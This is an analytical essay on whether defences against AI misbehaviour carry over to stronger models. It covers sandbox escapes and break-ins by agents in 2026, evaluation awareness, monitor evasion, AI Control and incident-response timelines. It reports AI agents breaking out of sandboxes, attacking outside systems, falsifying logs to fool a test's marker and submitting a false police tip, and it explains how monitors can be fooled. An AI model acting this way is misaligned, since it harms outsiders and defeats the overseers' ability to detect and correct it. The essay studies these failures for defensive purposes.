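Defences rely on different assumptions, which give a rough idea of how well each will work against stronger systems.

| Defence | What a stronger system would have to do to defeat it | Carry-over to expect |
|---|---|---|
| A patch for one flaw | Find another flaw | Low |
| A structural limit, such as no network connection or no stored passwords | Find a connection its operators overlooked, or get a person to make one | High, if the limit is really in place |
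| A detector | Leave fewer traces, or give the monitor a good excuse | Moderate, and falling as models improve |
| Training | Meet a situation the training didn't reach, or behave well only when watched | Uncertain |
| Skilled teams and legal powers | Act faster than people can decide, or look harmless to them | High for the skills, less so for the speed |

A patch fixes a particular flaw, so software patched against a weak model may still be open to a stronger one. Suppose a weak model can find two flaws in a piece of software, and a stronger model can find those two and eight more. If engineers fix the first two, tests with the weak model would show complete success, but the stronger model could still get in through the other eight. OpenAI's July repair failed in much the same way when its agents found a separate flaw within about two days. Patches protect better against a stronger model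 if defenders use that model to look for flaws before anything attacks.

A structural limit removes something that every attack of a certain kind needs. An agent on a machine with no network connection can't reach a stranger's server, however good it is at hacking, and it can't misuse a password that nobody stored there. A stronger system might still persuade a person to connect it, or hide something harmful in work that people later take off the machine and run.

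Many limits are less reliable than they sound. Anthropic's four break-ins happened in tests that were supposed to have no internet access. A software sandbox can have flaws, so it needs patches like other software. It may also reveal more than its operators intend. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research, despite countermeasures. Anthropic says the institute's hacking tests no longer have internet access by default. That change should work about as well on next year's models as on Mythos 5, as long as staff keep checking that the connection is off.

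How well a detector works against stronger systems depends on which traces it looks for. OpenAI's agents revealed themselves by overloading a server, a careless mistake that a better agent could easily avoid. Moving stolen data out of a victim's network is harder to avoid, because a thief who wants the data has to send it somewhere.

Training is a defence that changes what a model is inclined to do. It can fail if that inclination doesn't extend to new situations, even if the model never tries to defeat it. For example, a model that has learned to give up on short impossible exercises may not give up thirty hours into a long one. More capable models also have more options, including some that no trainer thought of, and are better at working out what their trainers reward.

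Skilled teams and legal powers can be used against many methods of attack. A responder who has learned to freeze a test, save the logs and call the victim can do the same for any model. CERT, founded after the Morris worm, later coordinated responses to kinds of attack that didn't exist when it was founded. But people take time to decide, and a legal power to demand a company's records helps only if officials can understand them.

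### The argument that the worst problems appear late

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that defences built against weak AI systems might not hold against stronger ones in *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagined people finding that smarter AI systems have fewer accidents and concluding that smarter systems are safer. Developers then test a very capable system in a sandbox and release it because it behaves well. But a hostile system that understood its situation would also behave well in order to be released. Bostrom called its later change of behaviour the treacherous turn.

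The sandbox test can't distinguish a friendly system from a hostile one that is willing to wait. If both pass 99 per cent of the time, even a hundred passes shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which one they have. Defences built on incidents would have a related weakness, since those incidents would come from the systems that didn't wait.

A treacherous turn can happen without a long-term plan. Bostrom also described a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it does this best by doing its work well. Once it is capable enough, it can do better by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The system was not pretending earlier. Because the option wasn't yet available, tests of its behaviour would not have exposed the problem, and a developer training it would have had no bad behaviour to correct.

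Yudkowsky generalized the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from very capable AI. He argued that many of the problems of such systems will not appear naturally in systems weak enough to be safe. One is that a system may learn to look better behaved than it is. He suggested that if we know nothing about when this starts, we might guess that about half of the problems will first appear after it, in systems that may already be deceiving their developers. He also expected that training away an early, crude version of a problem would produce only local patches, which would break in a much more intelligent system.

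The halfway guess is a placeholder, but the events of 2026 give some evidence about the order. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs to fool a test's automatic marker. A crude form of deception has therefore appeared in systems that could not do irreversible harm, and researchers can study it while mistakes can still be corrected. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the early appearance of deception also means that later problems will appear in systems already able to hide them.

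### The replies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that developers must succeed the first time they run a system that could kill everyone, but he thought they could learn a lot before then from trial and error and from experiments on smaller failures. He added that nothing forces a company to solve the problem before it builds a dangerous system.

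The disagreement is therefore about how closely the faults of weak systems resemble those of strong ones. Experiments on weak systems will help if a strong system has the same fault in a worse form. If its fault is new, they may help only by giving researchers better tools and more experience.

Another reply is that defenders gain stronger AI too. Anthropic, for example, needed Claude's help to search its transcripts for break-ins. But the strongest model available to a defender may be the one it doesn't trust. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) proposes having a weaker model that developers trust check the stronger model's work and send suspicious cases to people. In the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 checked code written by GPT-4. The method should work less well as the gap between the two models widens, because the stronger one can produce work that the weaker one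 can't evaluate.

The reply with the most practical support is that basic security limits attackers of every skill level. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency judged that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

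That is encouraging, because organisations developed most of this practice against human attackers, and it apparently still works on attackers with AI. But many of the attackers were using cheap open models, which are some months behind the best. The NCSC could judge only the attacks it knew about, and those that good practice wouldn't stop may also be the hardest to notice. It was also judging what good practice would do if organisations followed it, and many evidently don't. Hacking ability is growing fast, so the judgement will need regular updating.

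### How successive models behaved in the same tests

Researchers can test whether better training carries over by putting several models through the same simulated situation. Anthropic rebuilt its summer incidents as hacking exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Another AI model simulated the surrounding internet and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 per cent of runs. The later models Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 did so in 33 and 31 per cent of runs. Anthropic also ran a separate set of coding tasks that a model couldn't finish without probing its sandbox or breaking out of it.

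Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK institute used 100 simulated scenarios, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at a hacking challenge. They counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected with the challenge.

| Model, oldest first within each company | Severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted sandbox escape (Anthropic) | Attempted attack on an outsider (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
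|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | Not in this test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | Not in this test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not in this test | Not in this test | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Not in this test | Not in this test | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not in this test | Not in this test | 7% |
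| GPT-6 Astra | Not in this test | Not in this test | 32% |

Mythos 5 was an unusually bad model, and almost any successor would have looked better, so the fall after it is weak evidence of rapid learning. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did worse than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The sandbox figures are more encouraging because, apart from Mythos 5, they fall fairly steadily. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order of the models, which depends on how the model running the test behaves.

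A low rate can also come from a lack of ability. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in the British test, but its written reasons were mostly about practical obstacles, and its more capable successors attacked in 7 and then 32 per cent of runs. Opus 4.8's reasons were also mostly about obstacles, and the later Mythos 5 attacked far more often, though Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because it ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs. Safety that depends on a lack of ability disappears as models improve. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, their written reasons were mostly that the attack would be harmful or out of bounds, which is a better reason to expect them to hold back next time.

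Even so, models that behaved well in one test didn't always behave well in another. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays of the July incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack, though they had hardly ever attacked in the 100 scenarios. Ten models were tested over 2,250 runs, and in 42 per cent of runs the model continued the attack or prepared to. Perhaps a model that wouldn't start an attack will continue one that its own notes describe as under way. If so, tests that always start from the beginning won't detect the problem.

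Anthropic found similar unevenness when it resampled the real transcripts with different models. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time from the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan. But it almost never declined from the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its target's neighbours, while the older Opus 4.6 declined there about 85 per cent of the time. Mythos 5.1 declined roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time at all three points Anthropic tried, so its improvement seems broader.

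The best reason for hope about training comes from Anthropic's ten-point scale of biased reasoning, on which lower is better. Most of its older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. Anthropic hadn't been tracking this fault closely when it trained those two models, so changes it made for other reasons had reduced it. But developers can also lose an improvement between one model and the next without noticing. Mythos Preview, released in April, averaged about 2.4, and then Mythos 5 went back up to about 4. Anthropic thinks leaving out some of the alignment training probably contributed to the increase.

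### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. The British results for newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models attacked less but also showed more evaluation awareness.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish between two suspicions a model may have during a test. If it thinks its surroundings are simulated, it may attack because it believes nobody can be hurt, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves well because it thinks researchers are watching how it acts.

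GPT-6 Astra's attack rate may be too high because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote, correctly, that its tools were returning made-up results. The rates for the newer Claude models may be too low. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, while its successors did so much more often. The successors may have become less willing to attack strangers, or better at recognising when a test would penalise them for attacking.

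Some arithmetic helps to show how much awareness could explain. If a is the share of runs in which a model recognises the test, then:

observed attack rate = a × (rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (rate when unaware)

If models never attack when they recognise a test, then Mythos 5, which recognised the test in 2 per cent of runs and attacked in 60 per cent, attacked in about 61 per cent of the runs where it didn't recognise it. On the same assumption, if Opus 5 were just as willing to attack, it would have had to recognise the test in about 98 per cent of runs for its attack rate to be 1 per cent. That figure assumes that whether it recognised the test was unrelated to whether it would have attacked. If it recognised the test mainly in runs where it would otherwise have attacked, recognising it in about 60 per cent of runs would be enough.

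Anthropic has published figures, drawn from tools that examine a model's internal activity, for the share of audit transcripts in which the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) collects them in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*: 32 per cent for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2. If the 32 per cent figure also held in the British scenarios, awareness could account for at most 32 of the 59 points by which Opus 5's attack rate was lower than that of Mythos 5.

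So some of the improvement is probably real. Anthropic's experiments with real transcripts also suggest this, because Mythos 5.1 still usually declined even though those transcripts contained responses from the actual internet. But the 32 per cent comes from different tests, and the true share in these scenarios could be much higher. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

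As cheema points out, Anthropic's figures also don't show whether awareness of being tested made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers can investigate this by suppressing the internal activity associated with that awareness and rerunning the scenario. If the model then attacks more often, its good behaviour depended partly on knowing about the test. Developers' safety results would be much easier to interpret if they published the attack rates with and without suppression.

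Bad behaviour matters even when a model said its surroundings were fake, because the model may be wrong. If it is willing to do harm whenever it believes nothing is real, its safety depends on how often it makes that mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that models reasoned they were in a simulation in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic, although this was real use. Mythos 5 said the same during its real break-in.

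### How training can weaken a detector

Training can interfere with detection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts also applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

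This kind of training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scores well. If a written admission triggers the penalty, the model can avoid it by not taking the shortcut or by not mentioning it, and the two score equally well. A monitor that relied on such admissions would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the accident and more than one in three after it, though anyone who counted only the admissions would have thought the training had worked.

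Yudkowsky had predicted this in *AGI Ruin*, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That rule protects the monitor, but a company can break the rule unintentionally. If its monitor rejects one trained model after another until one passes, the model it releases may be better behaved or just harder for that monitor to read. The same could happen over several generations, as developers copy the training methods that produced models that passed.

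Each new incident will give developers another reason to train out the behaviour they saw. If they train against its visible signs, they may record fewer incidents later even though incidents have not become rarer.

### Monitors tried on attacks they weren't built for

Anthropic checked the transcripts of its first three incidents with several monitors it had designed for other purposes. The results give a rough idea of how well detectors work on unfamiliar attacks.

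The filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking were the most reliable defence. According to Anthropic, they flagged more than 40 per cent of the models' actions in each incident, and one flag is enough to end a session. They carried over well because they detect hacking itself, which all of these attacks required. But developers turn them off in hacking tests, where they would stop nearly every run, and the break-ins happened during such tests.

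Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product, blocks single actions that look dangerous and lets the agent carry on. It would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's activity looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode has instructions to allow. After three blocks in a row, the product prompts the user to decide whether to continue. If blocks were independent, any three consecutive actions would have a 29 per cent chance of triggering that prompt for Mythos 5 (0.66³), 17 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 0.03 per cent for the research model.

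The models also responded differently to being blocked. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Its changes were simple, and Anthropic saw no sophisticated attempt to fool the safeguard. A more capable model with the same persistence might well get through.

Anthropic's offline monitor, which Mythos 5's excuse had misled, would have caught the research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. Both results depended heavily on what the model wrote, which may change from one model to the next.

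Reis and La Cava (2025), in *Towards Integrated Alignment*, recommend combining detectors that work in different ways, such as one that judges a model's outputs and one that examines its internal activity. They argue mainly by analogy with immune systems and computer security, but basic probability also supports the recommendation. If two detectors each miss 20 per cent of attacks and their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of attacks will get past both. If they have the same weakness, they will miss the same 20 per cent, so the second adds nothing. For example, the same false justification in Mythos 5's reasoning might get past two monitors that both read it.

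### A fair test of carry-over

Few of these results directly test whether a defence still works against later models. A fair test would keep the whole defence unchanged, including its software, instructions and alarm thresholds, and try it against a later model that nobody had used in building it. If engineers adjust the defence after seeing the new model's attacks, the test measures how quickly they can adapt, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the old defence would have held.

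Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its summer incidents. This is little evidence that the monitors would hold against stronger systems, because the company built them in response to such incidents. The trial of its anti-hacking filters is a better test, since Anthropic made them for a different problem. But the filters and Mythos 5 belong to the same generation, and Mythos 5 wasn't trying to evade them. Anthropic could now test this by running its August monitors, unchanged, against Mythos 5.2.

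Testers should tell the newer model to beat the defence, because its ordinary behaviour shows what it is inclined to do, not what it can do. They should also tell it how the defence works, since future models' training data may include descriptions of the defence. Some runs should be harmless, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Testers should also rerun the older model alongside the newer one, in case the test has become easier or harder.

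Evaluators should report how many attacks a defence misses, as well as how many it catches. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of one model's attacks and 80 per cent of its successor's. The monitor has kept 84 per cent of its catch rate, but its miss rate has quadrupled, from 5 to 20 per cent. In ten independent attempts, the older model would get at least one attack past the monitor about 40 per cent of the time, and the newer model about 89 per cent of the time.

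A test that finds no failures also needs a large sample to show that the failure rate is low. If a monitor misses none of 300 independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The zero for Opus 5.5 in the British test also came from 300 runs, so the true rate could likewise be as high as 1 per cent. That limit may be slightly higher because the runs used each of the 100 scenarios three times and so may not be fully independent.

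The treacherous turn remains a problem even for a well-designed test, because a model could deliberately attack badly if it expected to gain by doing so. Testers can make this harder by training a copy of the model to break the defence and rewarding it for every success. If the trained copy does much better than the original, the original was either less skilled or holding back. Structural limits are easier to check, since engineers can confirm without the model's cooperation that a cable is unplugged or a password has been removed.

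## Whether the lesson arrives in time

A defence that would work against stronger systems can still come too late. Suppose an agent escapes in March and developers finish a sound fix in September. If a system that can beat the old defences starts running in June, nothing will be in place to stop it for three months.

### A simple test

The lesson arrives in time if

detection + diagnosis + sharing + repair < gap

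Detection lasts from the first sign of trouble until someone acts on it. Diagnosis lasts until investigators know enough about the cause to start fixing it, sharing lasts until other developers hear about it, and repair lasts until their new defences work. The gap runs from that first sign until a system appears that the old defences can't stop.

The gap ends when such a system first runs inside a company, which may be months before its release. OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the July attack. Repair is complete only when every developer able to run such a system has finished. If ten developers each had an independent 90 per cent chance of finishing in time, the chance that all ten would do so would be only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

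The dates from 2026 show how long the lesson of the Hugging Face breach took to pass from OpenAI to Anthropic. An agent posted the first message on the Artifactory board on 12 May. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came 68 days later, on 19 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts and stopped all its hacking tests. It had a first round of repairs in place by 31 August, 111 days after the first message.

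Anthropic took much longer to learn of its own January break-in. It found the case in August and disclosed it on 9 September, about eight months after it happened. By then the company had made repairs because of other incidents. If the January case had been its only warning, and the repairs had taken the same 41 days, they would have been finished about 280 days after the break-in.

Nobody knows how long the gap is. The table tries 90 days and a year, which are illustrative assumptions.

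| | OpenAI's message board | Anthropic's January break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 68 days | About seven months |
| Diagnosis and sharing | 2 days | About a month |
| Repair | 41 days | 41 days (assumed) |
| Total | 111 days | About 280 days |
| If the gap is 90 days | 21 days late | About 190 days late |
| If the gap is a year | 254 days early | About 85 days early |

Detection took up most of the time in both cases. An internal team at OpenAI saw the board around 26 May, and if the company had acted then, the total would have been 57 days. Stopping the test after the 27 June alert would have made it 89 days, slightly less than the shorter gap. Halving the time Anthropic spent on repairs would have saved only about 20 days. These alternatives assume that OpenAI would have told other companies about a problem that hadn't yet hurt anyone, which is doubtful.

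The starting date is also debatable, since a note asking for a missing file is hardly an incident. Counting from 26 May, when agents first reached the internet through Artifactory, gives 97 days. OpenAI's timeline starts earlier, with a stray file that an agent wrote to Artifactory on 20 April, which gives 133 days. Counting from any of these dates, the lesson arrives after the 90-day deadline but within the one-year deadline.

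The example probably makes the industry look faster than it is, because Anthropic reacted unusually quickly. The British institute's incident happened a week after OpenAI's disclosure, and the federal agencies didn't publish their voluntary practices until 16 October, 157 days after the first message. The diagnosis was also shallow. OpenAI knew in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but it took until August to publish a detailed account of why.

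### How long the gap might be

Developers don't wait for one model to finish its tests before training the next. On 11 June, 30 days after the first message, OpenAI began training the model that led the July attack. By 19 July it was also testing another unreleased model, from the same family as its next release, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI stresses that this model was distinct from Astra and was trained differently in its later stages, but says that agents running it found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to regain administrator access. One model's break-in had therefore helped another before OpenAI had learned anything from it.

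Hacking ability is easier to track than most abilities, because the UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The institute had hardened this network and hadn't planned any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack, never compromised the network.

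The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the models ran without their usual safeguards, and a set-up error gave them extra access at the start. The result suggests that a hardened network will no longer stop the best models if nobody is watching it, but it doesn't show that they could beat an alert security team.

It also gives a rough real-world gap of 203 days, from 12 May to 1 December, at least for that kind of defence. The true gap was shorter because the models were running before the institute published its results. A lesson that takes 280 days would have come too late even by this generous estimate, but one that takes 111 days might have come in time.

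Forecasters expect the gap to shrink. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), published in November by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, reports that all its forecasters now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

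These dates could be wrong, but we can use them to count how many more times defenders could go through the whole process. There are about 390 days from early December 2026 to the end of 2027, enough for three consecutive lessons at 111 days each or one at 280 days. By the middle of 2027, there would still be time for one of the faster lessons but none of the slower ones. If Sentinel's old date of 2031 were right, there would be time for 13 of the faster lessons or five of the slower ones. Several lessons can overlap, so these counts don't limit how much defenders can learn, but defenders have to repeat the process when a fix fails.

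AI that speeds up research should speed up repairs too, but it will probably do less to speed up decisions that people have to make, such as whether to halt an expensive test. Suppose 60 of the 111 days went on human decisions and the other 51 would shrink in step with AI progress. If the gap is a year at today's pace and progress becomes five times as fast, the lesson takes about 70 days (60 + 51/5) and the gap is 73, so the lesson arrives just in time. At six times the pace, the lesson takes about 69 days and the gap is 61, so it arrives too late. The split between human and automated work is invented, but the example shows why companies should decide in advance who can stop a test and when, so that there is less human delay during the emergency.

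Slower progress would help some lessons much more than others. If the pace halved, a 90-day gap would become 180 days, and the lesson from OpenAI's message board would arrive 69 days early instead of 21 days late. The lesson from the January break-in would still be about 100 days late, and would arrive in time only if progress fell to less than a third of its present pace. So slowing progress works best when companies also get better at noticing incidents, and would help less if they relaxed and took longer over repairs.

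OpenAI and Anthropic have not slowed down much. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that they had delayed some releases and paused some training, but that neither was stopping.

### OpenAI's repairs

OpenAI's first response was to turn things off. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and temporarily cut off all outside network access from its test environment. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had led the attack, and of models derived from it. People don't learn anything from a pause itself, but while it lasts it gives them more time to learn.

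In its August report, OpenAI set out a longer-term plan to isolate risky tests better, read more of its models' chains of thought, change how it trains the models and reorganise its response to incidents. It listed most of these measures under "changes made", although several were still in development.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers | Agents got out through one shared service | Required |
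| Monitors read chains of thought during training and tests | OpenAI wasn't doing this in the tests that led to the breach | Running for frontier models, with the goal of covering all work with tools |
| Responders can end an experiment, and should pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false | Staff let the June test continue | In force |
| Software finds and halts every test of a given kind | Staff overlooked one version of the model until 29 July | In development |
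| Tests stop automatically if nobody answers an alert | Nothing stops a test when responders are slow or absent | In development |
| Named people decide on pauses and restarts | Response leaders didn't know about the earlier sightings when tests resumed in July | Planned |

The isolation measures are the most reassuring. High-risk tests can no longer connect to the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for a few kinds of work. OpenAI designed the new system assuming that agents will sometimes take over a machine or a supporting service, so a single failure shouldn't let them out. This is a much broader lesson than the one it drew on 5 July, when it fixed Artifactory and kept using it. The company also plans to have its own models attack these barriers regularly, which should find some weaknesses before a test agent does.

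The 30-minute rule could make the response much faster. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. If they then take the full half-hour to decide, the activity should stop within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on 19 July. But the rule depends on what staff consider a false alarm. In June they correctly traced the suspicious traffic to a hacking test, and another team might do the same and conclude that the alert was false. OpenAI says it is writing a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would require escalation in a case like June's, provided responders know that the listed behaviours count even during a hacking test.

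OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. However, this tests those monitors only on the event that prompted them. It would have been worrying if they had failed, but their success doesn't show how well they would detect an unfamiliar attack.

OpenAI could run a better test with its existing records. Engineers who hadn't studied the July transcripts could build a monitor using only those from May and June, then check when it would have raised an alarm in July. That would be closer to defenders' actual task of using an old incident to catch a new one.

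The same caution applies to another encouraging result. After the breach, OpenAI gave models in ExploitGym the same standing instructions and software as the versions its customers use. With these, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If that had held in July, about seven agents would have joined the attack on Hugging Face instead of about 700. Seven might still have been enough, since agents copied methods that others had found. OpenAI also measured the fall in the test that had just gone wrong, so its size elsewhere is less clear.

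### Impossible tasks and outside testers

OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Some of the unsolved tasks may just be very hard, but the pattern suggests that agents looked for help mainly when they were stuck.

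Under Anthropic's rules for outside testers, a tester should confirm before a test that each task has a solution. This will sometimes be difficult, because the most informative tests of a new model contain problems no earlier model could solve. The tester can still check that the target is online and that someone, perhaps the task's designer, knows an answer.

The other rules in Anthropic's August post follow closely from what had gone wrong:

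- The test should run without internet access by default, and the tester should verify this every time. All four of Anthropic's break-ins began with a connection that somebody had left open.
- Before the test starts, the tester should have the model try to escape, under close supervision and with no internet connection, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.
- The instructions should tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet. When the old wording turned out to be false, it gave Mythos 5 a reason to think that everything it reached was simulated.
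- A monitor that knows the limits of the exercise should watch the run and end it if the model crosses them.

The change of wording is easy to make, and it would still make sense if the connection were open by mistake. However, some models have ignored clearer instructions than this, so changing the wording is no substitute for cutting the connection.

Anthropic stopped hacking tests by outside organisations while it wrote these rules, and briefly stopped its own. It also built the real-time classifier that now monitors its own hacking tests, and modified it for use in training so that models wouldn't be rewarded for evading it. When Anthropic ran other monitors over its recent internal tests, it found no model that had broken through its sandbox to reach something forbidden. It found several configuration mistakes that models had used, but none had led to harm outside. This was a good sign,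 because Anthropic could correct the mistakes before they contributed to a break-in.

The company's security drive in April had been large and well funded but less well targeted. Anthropic later acknowledged that the drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all", even though the break-ins happened because of evaluations. It had monitored some of its riskiest tests live, but in general it had only checked a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic started working on security in April out of foresight, but it learned where the weak point was only through an incident, which gives some support to the hopeful view.

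Similarly, Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. Anthropic says it had never tried such an exercise before the incidents and that other gaps probably remain.

### What came to light in October

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government. Anthropic judged these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

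Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the police tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't mentioned ordinary forms. A short list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, since nobody can think of everything a model might do on a random website.

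The police site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic noticed it about two months later. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip, which would have been a long delay if an officer had been following it up.

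Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until the company confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour. The company also said it was changing its training. The White House responded by directing AI companies to secure their systems, IANS reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

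Whether the August repairs failed depends on when the events in these disclosures happened, not on when the public heard about them, but a reader who saw the disclosures in October could easily have concluded that the repairs had failed.

| Event | When it happened | Relation to the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | Older event that Anthropic found in August, in transcripts its first search had missed |
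| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip | 18 July | Older event that Anthropic found in September |
| Claude submits 20 visa applications | May and August | The May forms are older, and the August ones may be a recurrence |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet again | 8 July | Recurrence two days after OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory |

OpenAI's case is the clearest recurrence, because the company had just tried to stop agents from using that service to get out. The visa forms are harder to classify. Claude submitted some in May, nobody corrected the problem, and it submitted more in August. But Anthropic's repairs that month were mostly for hacking tests and risky training, and filling in a government form is neither. It is fairer to say the repairs didn't cover this behaviour than that they failed to prevent it.

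Anthropic's first fix is still open to criticism as too narrow. In August it made "no internet" the default for hacking tests, but it didn't cut the connection for all internal evaluations until October, after it found trouble in other kinds of test. Anthropic said that most of the October cases involved persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't complete a task. This is a milder version of the recklessness found in the break-ins, so Anthropic already had reason to expect it outside hacking tests. The October rule is broad enough for evaluations, but it doesn't cover employees' everyday use of Claude, some of which also appeared in the disclosure.

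Better searching can make a successful repair look like a failure. For example, a company's search might find three incidents from the spring. The company then makes repairs and builds a better search, which finds four incidents from the autumn, so incidents seem to have increased. But when it runs the better search on the spring records, it finds ten. If the company did the same number of test runs in both seasons, incidents fell by 60 per cent. A fair comparison applies the same search to both periods and counts incidents by the date they happened.

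Incidents may also be discovered late. If Anthropic still took 81 days to find and report an incident like the false tip, by 5 December the public would have heard only about cases up to 15 September, barely two weeks after the August repairs. With a delay as long as the one for the January break-in, an incident from early September would not become public until around May 2027. The lack of reported recurrences so far is therefore weak evidence that the repairs work. It will become stronger if Anthropic can show that it now finds incidents within days.

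So far, both companies have taken less time to fix the known problems than to notice them, and their better fixes are no longer specific to one flaw. Those fixes are still mostly untested on new problems.

### A checklist for judging whether an incident has been learned from

Companies usually announce their remedies within weeks, long before anyone can tell whether they have worked. Outsiders can ask a company these questions immediately and again six months later, when more of the answers should be available. A company that can't answer one of them may still have learned something, but a company that can answer only the first two has investigated the incident without yet showing that it has learned from it.

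| Question | Good evidence | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Do investigators know why the system did it? | The behaviour stops in reruns that remove the supposed cause | The model's own explanation |
| Have they looked for earlier cases? | A dated list from a search of old records | A statement that no other cases are known |
| Have other organisations used the lesson? | They searched their own records or changed their tests | A public announcement |
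| Does the fix cover similar activities? | It applies to other tests, training and everyday internal use | It applies only to the test that failed |
| Does the fix work on something new? | It stops a later model, or an escape staged by outsiders, without any adjustment | It would have stopped the original incident |
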